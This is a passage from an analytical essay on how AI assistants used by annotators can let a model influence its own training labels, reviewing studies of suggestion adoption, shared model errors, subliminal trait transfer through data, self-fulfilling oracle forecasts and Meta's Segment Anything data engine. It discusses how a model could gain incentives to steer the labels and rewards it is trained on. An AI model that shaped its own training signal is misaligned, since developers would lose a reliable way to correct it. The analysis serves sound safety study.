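| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 0.42–0.54 |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 0.22–0.33 |

A majority vote can have a much higher adoption rate than the individual annotators. If five annotators each independently chose a suggested tag 45 percent of the time without help and 70 percent with it, the majority would choose it 41 percent of the time without help and 84 percent with it, close to the real results. The adoption rate would be about 0.45 for each annotator but 0.73 for the majority. Real tags vary in how obvious they are, so this is only a rough guide to what individuals did.

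Majority voting normally protects labels from one person's mistake, and it can also protect them from a single annotator who has copied from a chatbot. But if all five annotators see the same suggestion, voting can turn a moderate influence on each person into a strong influence on the label.

Annotators who saw suggestions didn't appear to be rushing. They were no faster than the control group, contrary to the researchers' prediction, although they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They failed basic checks of understanding about as often as the control group, and in most comparisons they reported more confidence. A developer who looked only at time spent, those checks and confidence would have had little reason to suspect that the labels had changed so much.

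The comparison is much better evidence of a causal effect than a count of AI use, because the researchers controlled who saw suggestions and used the same excerpts throughout. Each annotator took part in only one condition, so the result depends on the groups being similar at the start, which random assignment is meant to ensure. Differences between groups of Prolific workers seem unlikely to explain a doubling of the overlap, especially since Llama's suggestions also produced a high overlap (65 percent).

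The participants were crowd workers doing a subjective task on which people often disagreed even without AI. Schroeder and colleagues caution that specialists might stick to their own judgement more often. An adoption rate from this experiment shouldn't be applied to, say, doctors labeling scans.

### Higher scores from assisted labels

Schroeder and colleagues then used the labels as an answer key for the models that had made the suggestions. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when a model finds most of the tags in the key and adds few others. GPT-4 scored 0.47 on average against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the annotators had seen its suggestions.

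GPT-4's score rose most on a tag for health education and support by community organisations, from 0.20 to 0.76. On a tag for discussion of life after the pandemic, it scored 0.81 against both keys. GPT-4 already agreed well with unassisted annotators on that tag, so suggestions had less room to raise the score.

GPT-4's own tags were the same in both comparisons, so the whole gain came from the change in the answer key. A developer who tested an older model against unassisted labels and a newer one against assisted labels could easily mistake such a gain for an improvement in the model.

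Assisted labels can also change research conclusions. Unassisted annotators found only four excerpts in which people based their vaccine decision on data, making this the rarest personal motivation. Annotators who saw GPT-4's list found 19, enough to tie for second most common.

The experiment shows that the labels depended on the suggestions, which is what matters for the label path. It doesn't prove that the assisted labels were worse. The suggestions may have reminded annotators of tags they would otherwise have missed, and a subjective task has no independent answer key to check the labels against.

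It also doesn't show a model influencing its own training labels. GPT-4 and Llama were already trained, and the experiment used the labels only to score them. The other studies here don't show it either. They show people using AI or responding to suggestions, but none follows the resulting labels into the training of the model that helped produce them.

Some of the agreement between models and labels may not come from suggestions. When Schroeder and colleagues scored Llama against GPT-4's tags, it got 0.62, well above its score against unassisted annotators. A common cause, such as similar training data, could explain this. Labels made with GPT-4's help would therefore probably raise Llama's score too, even if no annotator had seen Llama's answers.

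### When annotators accept wrong suggestions

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people catch an assistant's mistakes by asking 2,784 annotators to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each of ten screens showed a table and a figure that supposedly came from an AI, and the annotator marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong, and they modelled the errors on those language models had made in earlier work.

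They measured two kinds of mistake. Undercorrection is the share of wrong suggestions that annotators accept, and overcorrection is the share of right suggestions that they reject. Undercorrection varied greatly with the type of error. Annotators accepted 18 percent of figures with errors such as swapped digits, and about 23 percent of those copied from the wrong year or emissions category. They accepted 69 percent of figures that broke the task's rules about which emissions to count.

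Overcorrection could be just as high. In one case, 79 percent of annotators rejected a correct figure that required specialist knowledge to recognise. Human review therefore seems to work well against errors that anyone can spot in the table, but poorly when the reviewer doesn't know the subject.

Accepting a wrong figure is not quite the same as adopting it. An annotator who misunderstood the rules might have chosen the same figure unaided, and Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions. Their design instead identifies what makes people more or less willing to correct an AI, because they randomly varied three features of the task:

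- whether annotators who rejected a figure had to enter the right one
- whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong
- whether the most accurate tenth of annotators would receive a bonus.

Annotators rejected fewer suggestions when they had to enter the right figure for each one they rejected. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones, so accuracy hardly changed (68 percent, against 66 percent without the requirement). A form can therefore raise the adoption of suggestions by making it more work to disagree than to agree.

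Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three suggestions made a meaningful difference. The second result counts against the idea that a few good early suggestions make annotators careless, although ten tables may be too few for trust to build up.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. Some annotators had completed a survey about AI and automation a week earlier. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall. The sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people may explain the correlation. The result still suggests that the adoption rate could change when a company hires different annotators, even if the assistant and the form stay the same.

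The experiment's data could also be used to measure influence directly. Everyone saw the same three tables first, and people were randomly assigned to see either right or wrong suggestions on them. Comparing the two groups' answers on those tables would show how much changing the suggestion changes the label. Beck and colleagues treated these tables as part of the set-up and based their performance measures on the other seven.

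### Combining use and adoption

The share of labels that repeat an assistant's answer because the annotator saw it equals the share of items on which annotators consult the assistant times the adoption rate on those items. If annotators consulted a chatbot on 10 percent of items and adopted its answer on 70 percent of those, the chatbot would determine 7 percent of the labels.

The published figures can't be combined this neatly. Xu and Malkin's 8 percent is a share of people, not items, and it already includes some adoption because those people were identified mainly by what they had pasted into their answers. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators received suggestions without asking for them. People who choose to open a chatbot may copy more readily than those annotators if they are stuck, or less if they only want to check a finished answer.

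A developer would therefore have to measure both quantities among their own annotators. If the chatbot were the model being trained and annotators adopted either answer equally often, the illustrative figure of 7 percent would make the gap in the control incentive definition 7 percentage points.

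## Does it matter whether the assistant is the model being trained or another one?

Annotators can adopt an assistant's answers equally often whether it is the model being trained or an unrelated one. But a control incentive also requires the trained model's output to reach the assistant, which may or may not happen regardless of whether both models have the same developer.

### The same weights, asked the same question

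In the closest case, the annotator pastes the question into a chatbot that runs on the weights in training. The diagram is a single chain:

trained model's policy → chatbot's reply → annotator → label → loss

This is a complete label path, so a control incentive is possible. But the same weights don't always produce the same reply, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. A model that gives "the Amazon" a probability of 90 percent will say something else in about one conversation in ten. A chatbot may also search the web. If a search result makes it reply "the Nile" whichever river it would have named without searching, the path is broken for that question, even though the annotator consulted the trained model.

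### The same weights, asked a reworded question

Annotators may not paste the question word for word. One might ask, "Is the Amazon longer than the Nile?" The policy then produces two different outputs:

policy → answer to the original question → loss

policy → reply to the reworded question → annotator → label → loss

Retraining the model to favour the Nile would probably change both outputs. There can therefore be a control incentive if the decision is the whole policy, but not if it is only the scored answer.

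Rubi and Johannes describe a similar leak in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. Their example is a counterfactual oracle, a system whose developers hide a random sample of its answers until the outcome is known and train it only on that sample. The people running it still want the hidden answers, so they may ask again in different words. The second answer can then influence the outcome that the developers use to score the hidden one. Similarly, hiding the trained model's answers from annotators achieves little if they can get the same answers by rephrasing the question.

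The size of the incentive depends on how often a policy change that flips the original answer also flips the reworded reply. In the example with an adoption rate of 0.4, the gap was 40 points. If the reworded reply flipped along with the original answer on only 80 percent of questions, the gap would average 32 points.

The surrounding text can matter a lot. In an experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a fine-tuned version of the language model Qwen was asked questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" It mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers when given the same standing instructions as in training. With no standing instructions, it mentioned them in 13 percent, not far above the original model's 9 percent.

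### Another fine-tune of the same base model

Companies often make several models by fine-tuning one base model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Suppose the annotator uses the company's released chatbot, and the company is training a new model from the same base. The diagram has two branches:

base model → trained model → scored answer → loss

base model → assistant → annotator → label → loss

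The base model is a common cause of the trained model's answer and the assistant's reply. Changing the answer doesn't change the reply, so there is no control incentive, however often the two agree. This could change if the company had made the assistant from an earlier checkpoint of the trained model, because the causal path would then depend on which version produced which output.

If the assistant and the model being trained share a base model, labels may also carry information that a reader can't see in them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their experiment, as Nief and colleagues describe it, the researchers give a "teacher" model instructions saying that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything else and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, without showing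 it the instructions. The student then sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues concluded that the teacher and student need to share a base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested which shared features matter, using small models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how often a student's preference for the animal exceeded every control's, and the median gain in those runs.

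| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

All five shares were well above chance, so transfer doesn't require a shared base model, but it was much weaker without one. Initial weights mattered less among the OLMo models. Pairs that shared only their initial weights beat every control in 37 percent of runs, compared with 48 percent for pairs that shared only their training data.

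Other tests between model families found no transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was very good at counting letters wrote answers to unrelated instructions. A student made from the same model gained 16.8 percentage points in letter counting by training on those answers. A student from another family, Nemotron, scored 9.5 percent, while its control scored 9.3 percent.

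Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artifact of LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights, because it disappeared when they trained every weight. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) also found little transfer with full training on 25,800 number lists. The student named the cat 3 percent of the time, against 87 percent with the smallest add-on. But full training did transfer the preference when they used far more data, and Tang and colleagues observed transfer with full training in a small Pythia model. The effect therefore seems to be real but sensitive to the training method.

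It's harder to say how much of this applies to assisted labeling. In these experiments the student trained on thousands of unedited outputs from one teacher. An annotator who reads a chatbot's reply and writes "the Nile" passes on much less of the chatbot's output. Still, the signal can survive some loss of detail. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. Training on the new lists preserved 40 to 92 percent of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo.

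Ratings may also carry a preference. Feng and colleagues studied a method that selects from existing pairs of answers. It chooses the pairs for which a biased teacher's instructions most increase the teacher's preference for the better-rated answer. Students trained on these pairs can acquire the bias even though the teacher wrote none of the text. An annotator who copies a chatbot's ratings selects less deliberately, and nobody in these studies tested whether that would be enough to pass on a bias.

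In all these experiments, the influence runs from the teacher to the student. If the assistant is the teacher, the trained model may pick up its traits, but this does not let the trained model influence the assistant's next reply.

### A different developer's model

An assistant from an unrelated developer has a similar diagram, with a weaker common cause:

shared web pages and training methods → trained model → scored answer → loss

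shared web pages and training methods → assistant → annotator → label → loss

Here too, the trained model's output can't affect the label. But models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. In a set of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In another set of 349 models, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

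Being from the same company was associated with 2 percentage points more agreement on errors between models in the smaller set and 7 points more in the larger one. More accurate models also agreed more on errors, even when they came from different companies. A better assistant may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them with the model being trained.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that recent models tend to make errors on the same questions. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs with known labels. The models were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err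 together.

When Hossain and colleagues added three of Google's Gemini models, the average correlation was about the same between companies (0.42) as within Google (0.40). It was only 0.07 between these frontier models and smaller open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. The experiment doesn't identify the cause. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since models that correctly answer a wrongly keyed question appear to make the same error. When models are right more than 90 percent of the time, even a few wrong keys could account for a large share of their apparent errors.

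Suppose the trained model and the assistant each choose wrongly on 8 percent of pairs. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.64 percent of pairs. At 7.7 times that rate, both would be wrong on about 4.9 percent. If annotators adopted the assistant's choice 70 percent of the time, about 3.4 percent of all labels would copy an error that the trained model also makes, compared with 0.4 percent if errors were independent, and training would reinforce those errors. Another 2.2 percent of labels would copy a mistake that the trained model doesn't make, and training would push the model towards it.

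The trained model can't influence any of this, but the labels may still be bad, and the errors are hard to notice because the loss is low on mistakes that both models make.

Consulting several chatbots helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate logically, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine disagreed with that majority on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. By a standard statistical formula, the nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they matched the human majority 91 percent of the time. Many of the items were ambiguous, so some of the models' disagreements with the majority may be reasonable minority readings.

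The company that made an assistant is therefore a poor guide to whether its errors will be independent. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better one by testing how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten another's. Across 703 pairs of models, they measured shared wrong answers on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance. The most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the most different scored 0.086. Choosing an assistant that writes differently from the model being trained might help, but even the most different pairs shared more errors than expected by chance.

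A less capable assistant's errors can also be more independent, though it will usually make more of them. In the test by Hossain and colleagues, adding five open-weight models to a panel of six frontier models doubled the panel's independent information. The larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

A different developer's model removes control only if the trained model's output doesn't reach it in some other way. If the annotator's job is to rate the trained model's answers, they will probably paste those answers into the chatbot:

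trained model's answer → assistant's verdict → annotator → rating → training

A model being trained can influence the ratings of its answers whichever company made the assistant, because the assistant assesses those answers. Switching to a different assistant can remove the model's control over an answer key that annotators write separately, but not its control over ratings of its own work.

*Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) describes a system in which one model writes research reports and scores them, and the scores help determine its reward. The model affects the scores both through the reports it writes and through the weights it uses to score them. Using a separate model to score the reports would remove the influence through shared weights, but the reports would still affect the scores.

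### A different model trained on the trained model's outputs

An assistant can have a different name, developer and base model, and still depend on the trained model because it learned from that model's outputs:

trained model's outputs → assistant's training data → assistant → annotator → label → loss

This is a complete label path with an extra stage. It allows a control incentive, whereas two fine-tunes of the same base model do not, even though they may be more alike. The incentive could be small. If changing the trained model's answer to a question changed the assistant's reply 10 percent of the time, the gap would be 4 percentage points at an adoption rate of 0.4.

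*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about how much of the effect remains after the extra stage. The researchers trained student models on text from GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5, then asked both models to judge the students' answers. Their score measures how much each judge favours its own student, relative to the average of the two judges. It was 23.6 percent when the students learned directly from the judges. When the researchers trained new students on the first students' answers, the score was still 19.3 percent if both rounds of training used the same instructions, and 22.3 percent if they used different ones.

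One extra round of training therefore barely weakened the connection. By comparison, the score was 8.9 percent when the judge was a closely related version of the model that wrote the training text, and 2.8 percent when it was a more distant one from the same company. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as judges, however, the score was close to zero even for direct students. The experiment also measures favouritism between models, not how far annotators pass an assistant's habits into labels.

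### Two predictors that influence each other

Two models that can affect each other's labels can produce self-fulfilling answers even if neither sees its own answer. Rubi and Johannes make this argument about two companies that each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts the price as if nobody would see its own forecast, but it accounts for how people will react to the other oracle's forecast. The only stable forecasts are ones that come true once people react to them, and hiding each oracle's own answer was supposed to prevent such forecasts.

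Armstrong and O'Rorke's simulated market shows how this can happen. In that market, publishing a forecast makes the profit 4.2 plus 60 percent of the forecast. Suppose one oracle starts by forecasting 6, the profit if no forecast were published. The other predicts the profit if people see only that forecast, which is 7.8. The first then revises its forecast to about 8.9, and the two keep adjusting until they reach 10.5. A single oracle that took its own influence into account would make the same self-fulfilling forecast.

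The argument assumes that each oracle knows that the other exists and that people will see the other's forecast. It also assumes that each can accurately predict the other's forecast, including the other's predictions about its own. Rubi and Johannes note that this mutual prediction may run out of computing power before it reaches a stable answer.

They also assume that hiding one oracle's answer makes little difference to the world, because people still have the other's. This assumption matters. Suppose each forecast had half the effect, so that the profit with just one published was 5.1 plus 30 percent of that forecast. The two oracles would then settle on about 7.3. With both forecasts published, the profit would be about 8.6, so both forecasts would be wrong.

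Suppose company A's annotators consult company B's chatbot, and B's annotators consult A's. Both groups behave as in the first labeling example, with an adoption rate of 0.4. If both models answer 0, each label is 0 with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58, so neither model can improve its match rate by switching to 1 on its own. Both models can therefore keep giving an answer that 70 percent of unaided annotators would reject. This can happen at any adoption rate above about 0.29.

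This can happen even if the models don't reason about each other. If both start out answering 0, perhaps because they learned from the same misleading web pages, ordinary training on these labels would keep them answering 0. A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* raised a similar concern about groups that each hide their own oracle's answers at random. Unless the groups hide the answers at the same times, each oracle learns from events that the other oracles have influenced. The commenter gave only a rough example, about rival stock market forecasts.

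If the companies keep retraining, A's replies affect B's labels, which affect B's later replies and eventually A's own labels. Neither company would find this label path by checking whether its annotators use its own chatbot, because the path runs through the other company.

### What developers disclose

To tell these cases apart, an outsider needs to know which model assisted the annotators, which base model it came from and whose outputs it learned from. Li and colleagues say that most language models' training data is undisclosed and that there is little public documentation of which models learned from which others. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether another company's assistant is unrelated to the model being trained or was trained on that model's outputs.

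Similar behaviour doesn't settle the question either. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although they knew of no public statement that the two were directly related. The models might share an origin, or one might have learned from the other.

Some developers describe a loop openly. The *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) explains that in its recommendation system, the model's outputs help train an AI evaluator. The evaluator's judgements train a reward model, which then guides further training of the original model. The report calls this a "flywheel effect" and presents it as an advantage. This description shows a complete path from the model's outputs to its later rewards, but calculating the strength of the incentive would also require knowing how much a change in those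 outputs changes the evaluator's judgements.

Public documents can at best describe the assistants a developer knows about. When a company bans chatbots, as Mercor does, a contractor who uses one has good reason not to disclose which one.

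## Does it matter when the assistant and the labels are fixed?

A model can't influence a label that an annotator has already written. Even if the annotators' chatbot runs on the same weights the developer is about to train, the schedule may prevent the model from influencing its training labels, or allow only an older version of it to do so.

A frozen assistant keeps the weights it had before the training run began, whereas an updated assistant gets new weights while annotators are still labeling. In offline labeling, annotators finish all the labels before the training run that uses them. In online labeling, they keep labeling while the model trains.

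This gives four combinations. In the diagrams below, the assistant is always some version of the model being trained. Annotators see that model's answers only through the assistant, unless the text says otherwise.

### Frozen assistant, offline labeling

Suppose a company has a finished chatbot, version 0. Annotators consult it throughout January, and the company trains version 1 on their labels in February:

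version 0's replies → annotators → January labels → version 1's loss

The path to the labels starts from version 0's replies. No such path starts from version 1's outputs, because the labels are complete before version 1 produces any. Version 1 therefore has no control incentive on its labels, even if it begins training as an exact copy of version 0 and closely agrees with the labels.

If the company keeps version 0 as the assistant for the next round, the diagram repeats:

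version 0's replies → annotators → March labels → version 2's loss

Version 1's outputs don't appear in this chain, so they can't affect version 2's labels either.

### Updated assistant, offline labeling

Now suppose the company collects labels in January and February for a single training run in March. At the end of January, it trains version 1 on the labels so far and gives it to the annotators as their new assistant:

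version 0's January replies → January labels → version 1 → version 1's February replies → February labels → version 2's loss

The January labels also go straight into version 2's training set, so version 0's January replies can affect version 2's loss in two ways. Version 1's February replies can affect it in one. Version 2's own outputs still can't affect its labels, because the annotators finish before March.

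### Frozen assistant, online labeling

In this arrangement, annotators add labels every week while the model trains, but they consult version 0 throughout:

version 0's replies → week 1 labels → model's weights in week 2 → week 2 answers → week 2 loss

version 0's replies → week 2 labels → week 2 loss

The model and the labels both change from week to week, but the model's answers don't affect the labels. Collecting labels during training doesn't by itself let the model influence them.

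A path does appear if the annotator or the assistant sees the current model's outputs, for instance when annotators paste the answers they are rating into version 0:

model's week 1 answers → version 0's verdicts → annotators → week 1 ratings → later training

This path starts with the answers of the model being trained, even though the assistant's weights never change. Everitt and colleagues draw a similar path in their diagram of reward modeling, a method that uses human feedback to learn what to reward. The feedback at each step depends on the agent's past actions, and a model trained on all the feedback so far produces the next reward. The agent's action in step 1 can therefore change its reward in step 2.

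### Updated assistant, online labeling

Finally, the company might give annotators the newest checkpoint every week:

week 1 replies → week 1 labels → week 2 weights → week 2 replies → week 2 labels → week 3 weights and loss

The week 1 replies affect the labels that the model trains on next, and that training changes its weights, which affects later labels too. The week 2 replies open another path, through which the model's outputs can influence its own training within one run even if annotators never see the answers scored in training.

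An update to an unrelated company's chatbot may also change the labels, but it doesn't create a path.

| Assistant | Labeling | Can the model's outputs during a run change that run's labels? | Where a path to the loss can start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Offline | No | Replies of the snapshot that serves as the assistant |
| Updated | Offline | No | Replies of any version that annotators used before the run |
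| Frozen | Online | Only if annotators or the assistant see them | The snapshot's replies, plus any current outputs that people or the assistant see |
| Updated | Online | Yes, if the updates come from the trained model | Replies from any earlier round, including rounds within the run |

### How long an early answer lasts

Freezing the assistant stops later models from influencing the labels, but it can also preserve a mistake. In the first labeling example, annotators adopted the assistant's answer 40 percent of the time and otherwise chose answer 1 with probability 0.7. Suppose version 0 always answers 0, and training produces a model that gives each answer as often as the labels do.

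If version 0 remains the assistant, in every round 42 percent of the labels are 1. If each new model becomes the next assistant, the share rises from 42 percent in the first round to 58.8 percent in the second and 65.5 percent in the third, and it keeps approaching 70 percent, the share among unaided annotators.

If version 0 had always answered 1, the shares with an updated assistant would have been 82, 74.8 and 71.9 percent. Changing version 0's answer therefore changes the share by 40 percentage points in the first round, 16 in the second and 6.4 in the third. With a frozen assistant, it changes the share by 40 points in every round.

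Updating doesn't always correct the mistake. If each model gives only its most likely answer, the new models keep answering 0, as the two companies' models did in the earlier example.

Updating the assistant can even make things worse if annotators accept some answers more readily than others. In the earlier example, annotators repeated the assistant's answer with probability 0.3 when it was 1 and 0.8 when it was 0, and unaided annotators chose answer 1 in 55 percent of cases. Suppose version 0 does too. If version 0 remains the assistant, about 43 percent of the labels are 1 in every round. If the assistant is updated each round, the share falls to 36 percent in the second round and 31 percent in the third, and it settles near 26 percent. Each model only reproduces the proportions in its training labels, but the annotators' uneven acceptance shifts them further toward answer 0 each round.

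Kehrenberg and colleagues describe performative prediction as this kind of loop, in which developers train a model, the model changes the data, and the developers train again. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that results from its use, so retraining doesn't change it. In the examples where models copy the labels' proportions, the stable points are 70 percent and about 26 percent.

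In their standard version of the loop, the data depend only on the latest model. That assumption fails if a developer keeps old labels. In the first example, a third model trained equally on the labels from all three rounds would give answer 1 only 54 percent of the time, instead of 65.5 percent, because the labels from version 0's round would still be in the training set.

### From one generation of models to the next

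Offline labeling protects each training run from its own outputs, but a company that trains one model after another may still connect them. If every finished model helps to label data for its successor, the diagram over three generations is:

version 0's replies → version 1's labels → version 1 → version 1's replies → version 2's labels → version 2

Some training proposals create this connection on purpose. In iterated distillation and amplification, for example, a person splits a hard question into simpler ones, has an existing system answer them, and combines the answers into an approximate answer to the hard question. In the supervised version, as Everitt and colleagues describe it, developers then train a more powerful system with that approximate answer as the label. That system can answer the simpler questions in the next round.

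The existing system's answers can therefore affect its successor's loss. If developers trained the existing system only on its own labels, this is a side effect, not a control incentive, because the successor's loss isn't part of the existing system's utility.

The conclusion changes if something selects the earlier answers for their later effect. Suppose a company tries several assistants and keeps the one whose successor has the lowest loss on the labels that assistant helped write. The decision is then the company's choice of assistant, which affects, through the labels, the loss the company is trying to reduce. An assistant could win this comparison by making the labels easy to predict without making them more accurate.

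A diagram can also omit the earlier models. Everitt and colleagues note that reward modeling can use previously trained agents to help train more powerful ones, and suggest treating those agents as part of the process that generates the feedback. This is reasonable for studying the new agent's incentives, but it leaves the earlier agents without decision nodes, so nobody could use the diagram to trace a path from their choices.

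### When a product name hides an update

A chatbot's name usually refers to a service, and the company that runs the service can change the weights behind it while keeping the name. A developer whose annotators use the same chatbot throughout may therefore be wrong to believe that the assistant is frozen.

Suppose a company begins training a model in January, and its annotators consult the company's public chatbot, which runs on an older release. In February, the company moves the chatbot to a checkpoint of the model in training. The annotators open the same page and may notice nothing:

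January: older release → replies → labels → loss

February: model's January training → new checkpoint → replies → labels → later loss

At an adoption rate of 0.4, changing the checkpoint's answer would shift the February labels by 40 points and wouldn't affect the January labels. If annotators wrote half the labels in each month, the average shift would be 20 points. A developer who tested only the January labels would find no influence from the trained model and might wrongly assume it had no influence on the rest of the project.

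The assistant's name therefore isn't enough to place a project in the table. The developer needs to know which weights produced each reply, or at least the exact version and date. The problem is smaller if annotators use a downloaded copy of the weights, because it stays the same until someone replaces it.

A chatbot's replies can also change while its weights stay fixed, for example if a company rewrites its standing instructions or connects it to a different search engine. This could change the labels, but the trained model influences them this way only if its outputs affected the new instructions or search results.

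### The Segment Anything data engine

*Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) describes a large image segmentation project in which a model helped produce its own training labels. Each label is a mask, which marks the pixels that belong to one object in an image. Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) produces a mask when someone clicks on an object or draws a box around it.

The team needed far more masks than existed, so it built a three-stage "data engine" that alternated between using SAM to collect masks and using the new masks to improve SAM.

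| Stage | How masks were made | Retrainings | New masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted-manual | Annotators clicked on objects, and SAM produced masks that they could correct with a brush and eraser | 6 | 4.3 million |
| Semi-automatic | The software filled in confident masks, and annotators added the remaining objects | 5 | 5.9 million |
| Fully automatic | SAM produced masks from a grid of points, without annotators | None reported | 1.1 billion |

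SAM had learned from public datasets before the assisted-manual stage. Once annotators had produced enough masks, the team retrained it using only the new ones and continued the cycle:

early SAM's proposals → annotators' corrections → stored masks → retrained SAM → new proposals → new stored masks → later loss

This is a complete path from SAM's outputs to its later labels, so early proposals could influence later training however the runs are counted. If each retraining counts as a separate run on stored masks, the labeling was offline and the path ran from one version to the next. If the whole stage counts as one run, the labeling was online with an updated assistant.

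How strongly they did so is less clear. The average time per mask fell from 34 to 14 seconds during the assisted-manual stage as the model improved, which suggests that annotators had less to correct. The team also asked professional annotators to improve about 50,000 automatic masks from 500 images, then measured how much each mask overlapped with its improved version (the area they shared divided by the total area they covered). The overlap was above 90 percent for 94 percent of the masks.

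Mintun and colleagues treat the small changes as evidence of quality, and note that earlier work found 85 to 91 percent overlap between different annotators. But people who start from a finished mask may leave a boundary they would have drawn differently. The annotators also made their corrections with SAM's help. To separate the quality of SAM's masks from their influence on the annotators, the team would have needed people to mark the same objects without seeing SAM's proposals.

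The released model stood in a different position from the early versions. For the fully automatic stage, the team trained a special version of SAM on the masks from the two earlier stages. That version produced the 1.1 billion masks, and the released model learned only from those:

early SAM's proposals → corrected masks → special version → automatic masks → released SAM's loss

A frozen model labeled the released model's training data offline, so the released model's own outputs had no effect on its labels. Early proposals could still affect the released model through two further steps. Adding the corrected masks to the training data improved accuracy only marginally, so the team left them out of the default version.

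### Did SAM's training reward influence over the masks?

SAM's proposals could affect later labels through the data engine, but the loss treated each stored mask as fixed. Mintun and colleagues describe no reward for getting annotators to accept a proposal.

During training, software simulated the annotator. It made an initial click or box, SAM predicted a mask, and the software then placed further clicks where the prediction differed from the stored mask. SAM's prediction therefore affected the next click but never changed the stored mask. Because the simulated annotator could correct SAM but never accept its prediction over the stored mask, SAM couldn't learn during training that a particular proposal would persuade someone.

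That is a good reason to doubt that SAM learned to steer its annotators, but it doesn't settle the question for the whole project. The team also changed the model's architecture and chose when to retrain it, and such choices can favour versions whose masks people accept. The published results show that SAM had a way to influence its later labels and that its masks were useful for training, but not that it adapted its proposals because of their effect on those labels. Whether repeated retraining can produce such adaptation without anyone intending it depends on the learning algorithm.

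### How later versions collected labels

*SAM 2* (2024) extended the task to video, where the label is a mask that follows an object from frame to frame. At first, annotators marked every frame with help from the original SAM. Later they used SAM 2 to carry a mask through the video and corrected it where necessary. The team retrained the model twice while it accepted only masks as input, and five more times after it could also respond to clicks.

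In a controlled comparison, annotators edited every frame when they used only the original SAM, but an average of 19 percent of frames when they used the complete SAM 2. On the other frames, the model's prediction became the label unchanged. Most of those predictions may have been right, since 89 percent of the masks overlapped by more than 75 percent with those made using the original SAM. For small objects, the figure was 73 percent. Some of the difference may be ordinary disagreement between annotators.

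The team had annotators label the validation and test videos by the original method, to reduce any bias towards SAM 2. That method used a frozen assistant, so SAM 2's proposals couldn't raise its score by changing those labels. As the team added data from each phase, SAM 2's score rose from 50.0 to 63.2 on the validation videos and from 62.5 to 71.5 on nine other benchmarks. The improvement is therefore hard to explain as SAM 2 learning to match labels it had influenced.

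The test labels weren't wholly independent of SAM 2's training, though. SAM 2 was also trained on masks that the original SAM had generated automatically, so the original SAM could have influenced both SAM 2's predictions and the test labels.

*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a more automated process. The model finds every object that matches a short phrase, such as "striped cat". To collect labels, one AI model suggests phrases for an image and another proposes the masks. Verifiers accept or reject each mask and check whether any matching object is missing. People correct the cases that fail the check for missing objects.

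At first, the older SAM 2 proposed the masks with an object detector, and people did all the verification. This produced 4.3 million pairs of images and phrases for training the first SAM 3, which then took over proposing masks. The team used the human verdicts to train AI verifiers based on Meta's language model Llama 3.2. In the next phase, the team updated SAM 3 six times and added 122 million pairs. In the third, it retrained SAM 3 seven times and the verifiers three times, and added 19.5 million pairs. In the final phase, it applied the process to video.

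In this arrangement, people correct masks with a frozen assistant, a tool that runs on the original SAM. But the current version of SAM 3 proposes the masks they correct, so SAM 3's outputs can still influence its later training labels.

The AI verifiers add another. Human verdicts on early proposals shape the verifiers, which then decide which later masks enter the training set:

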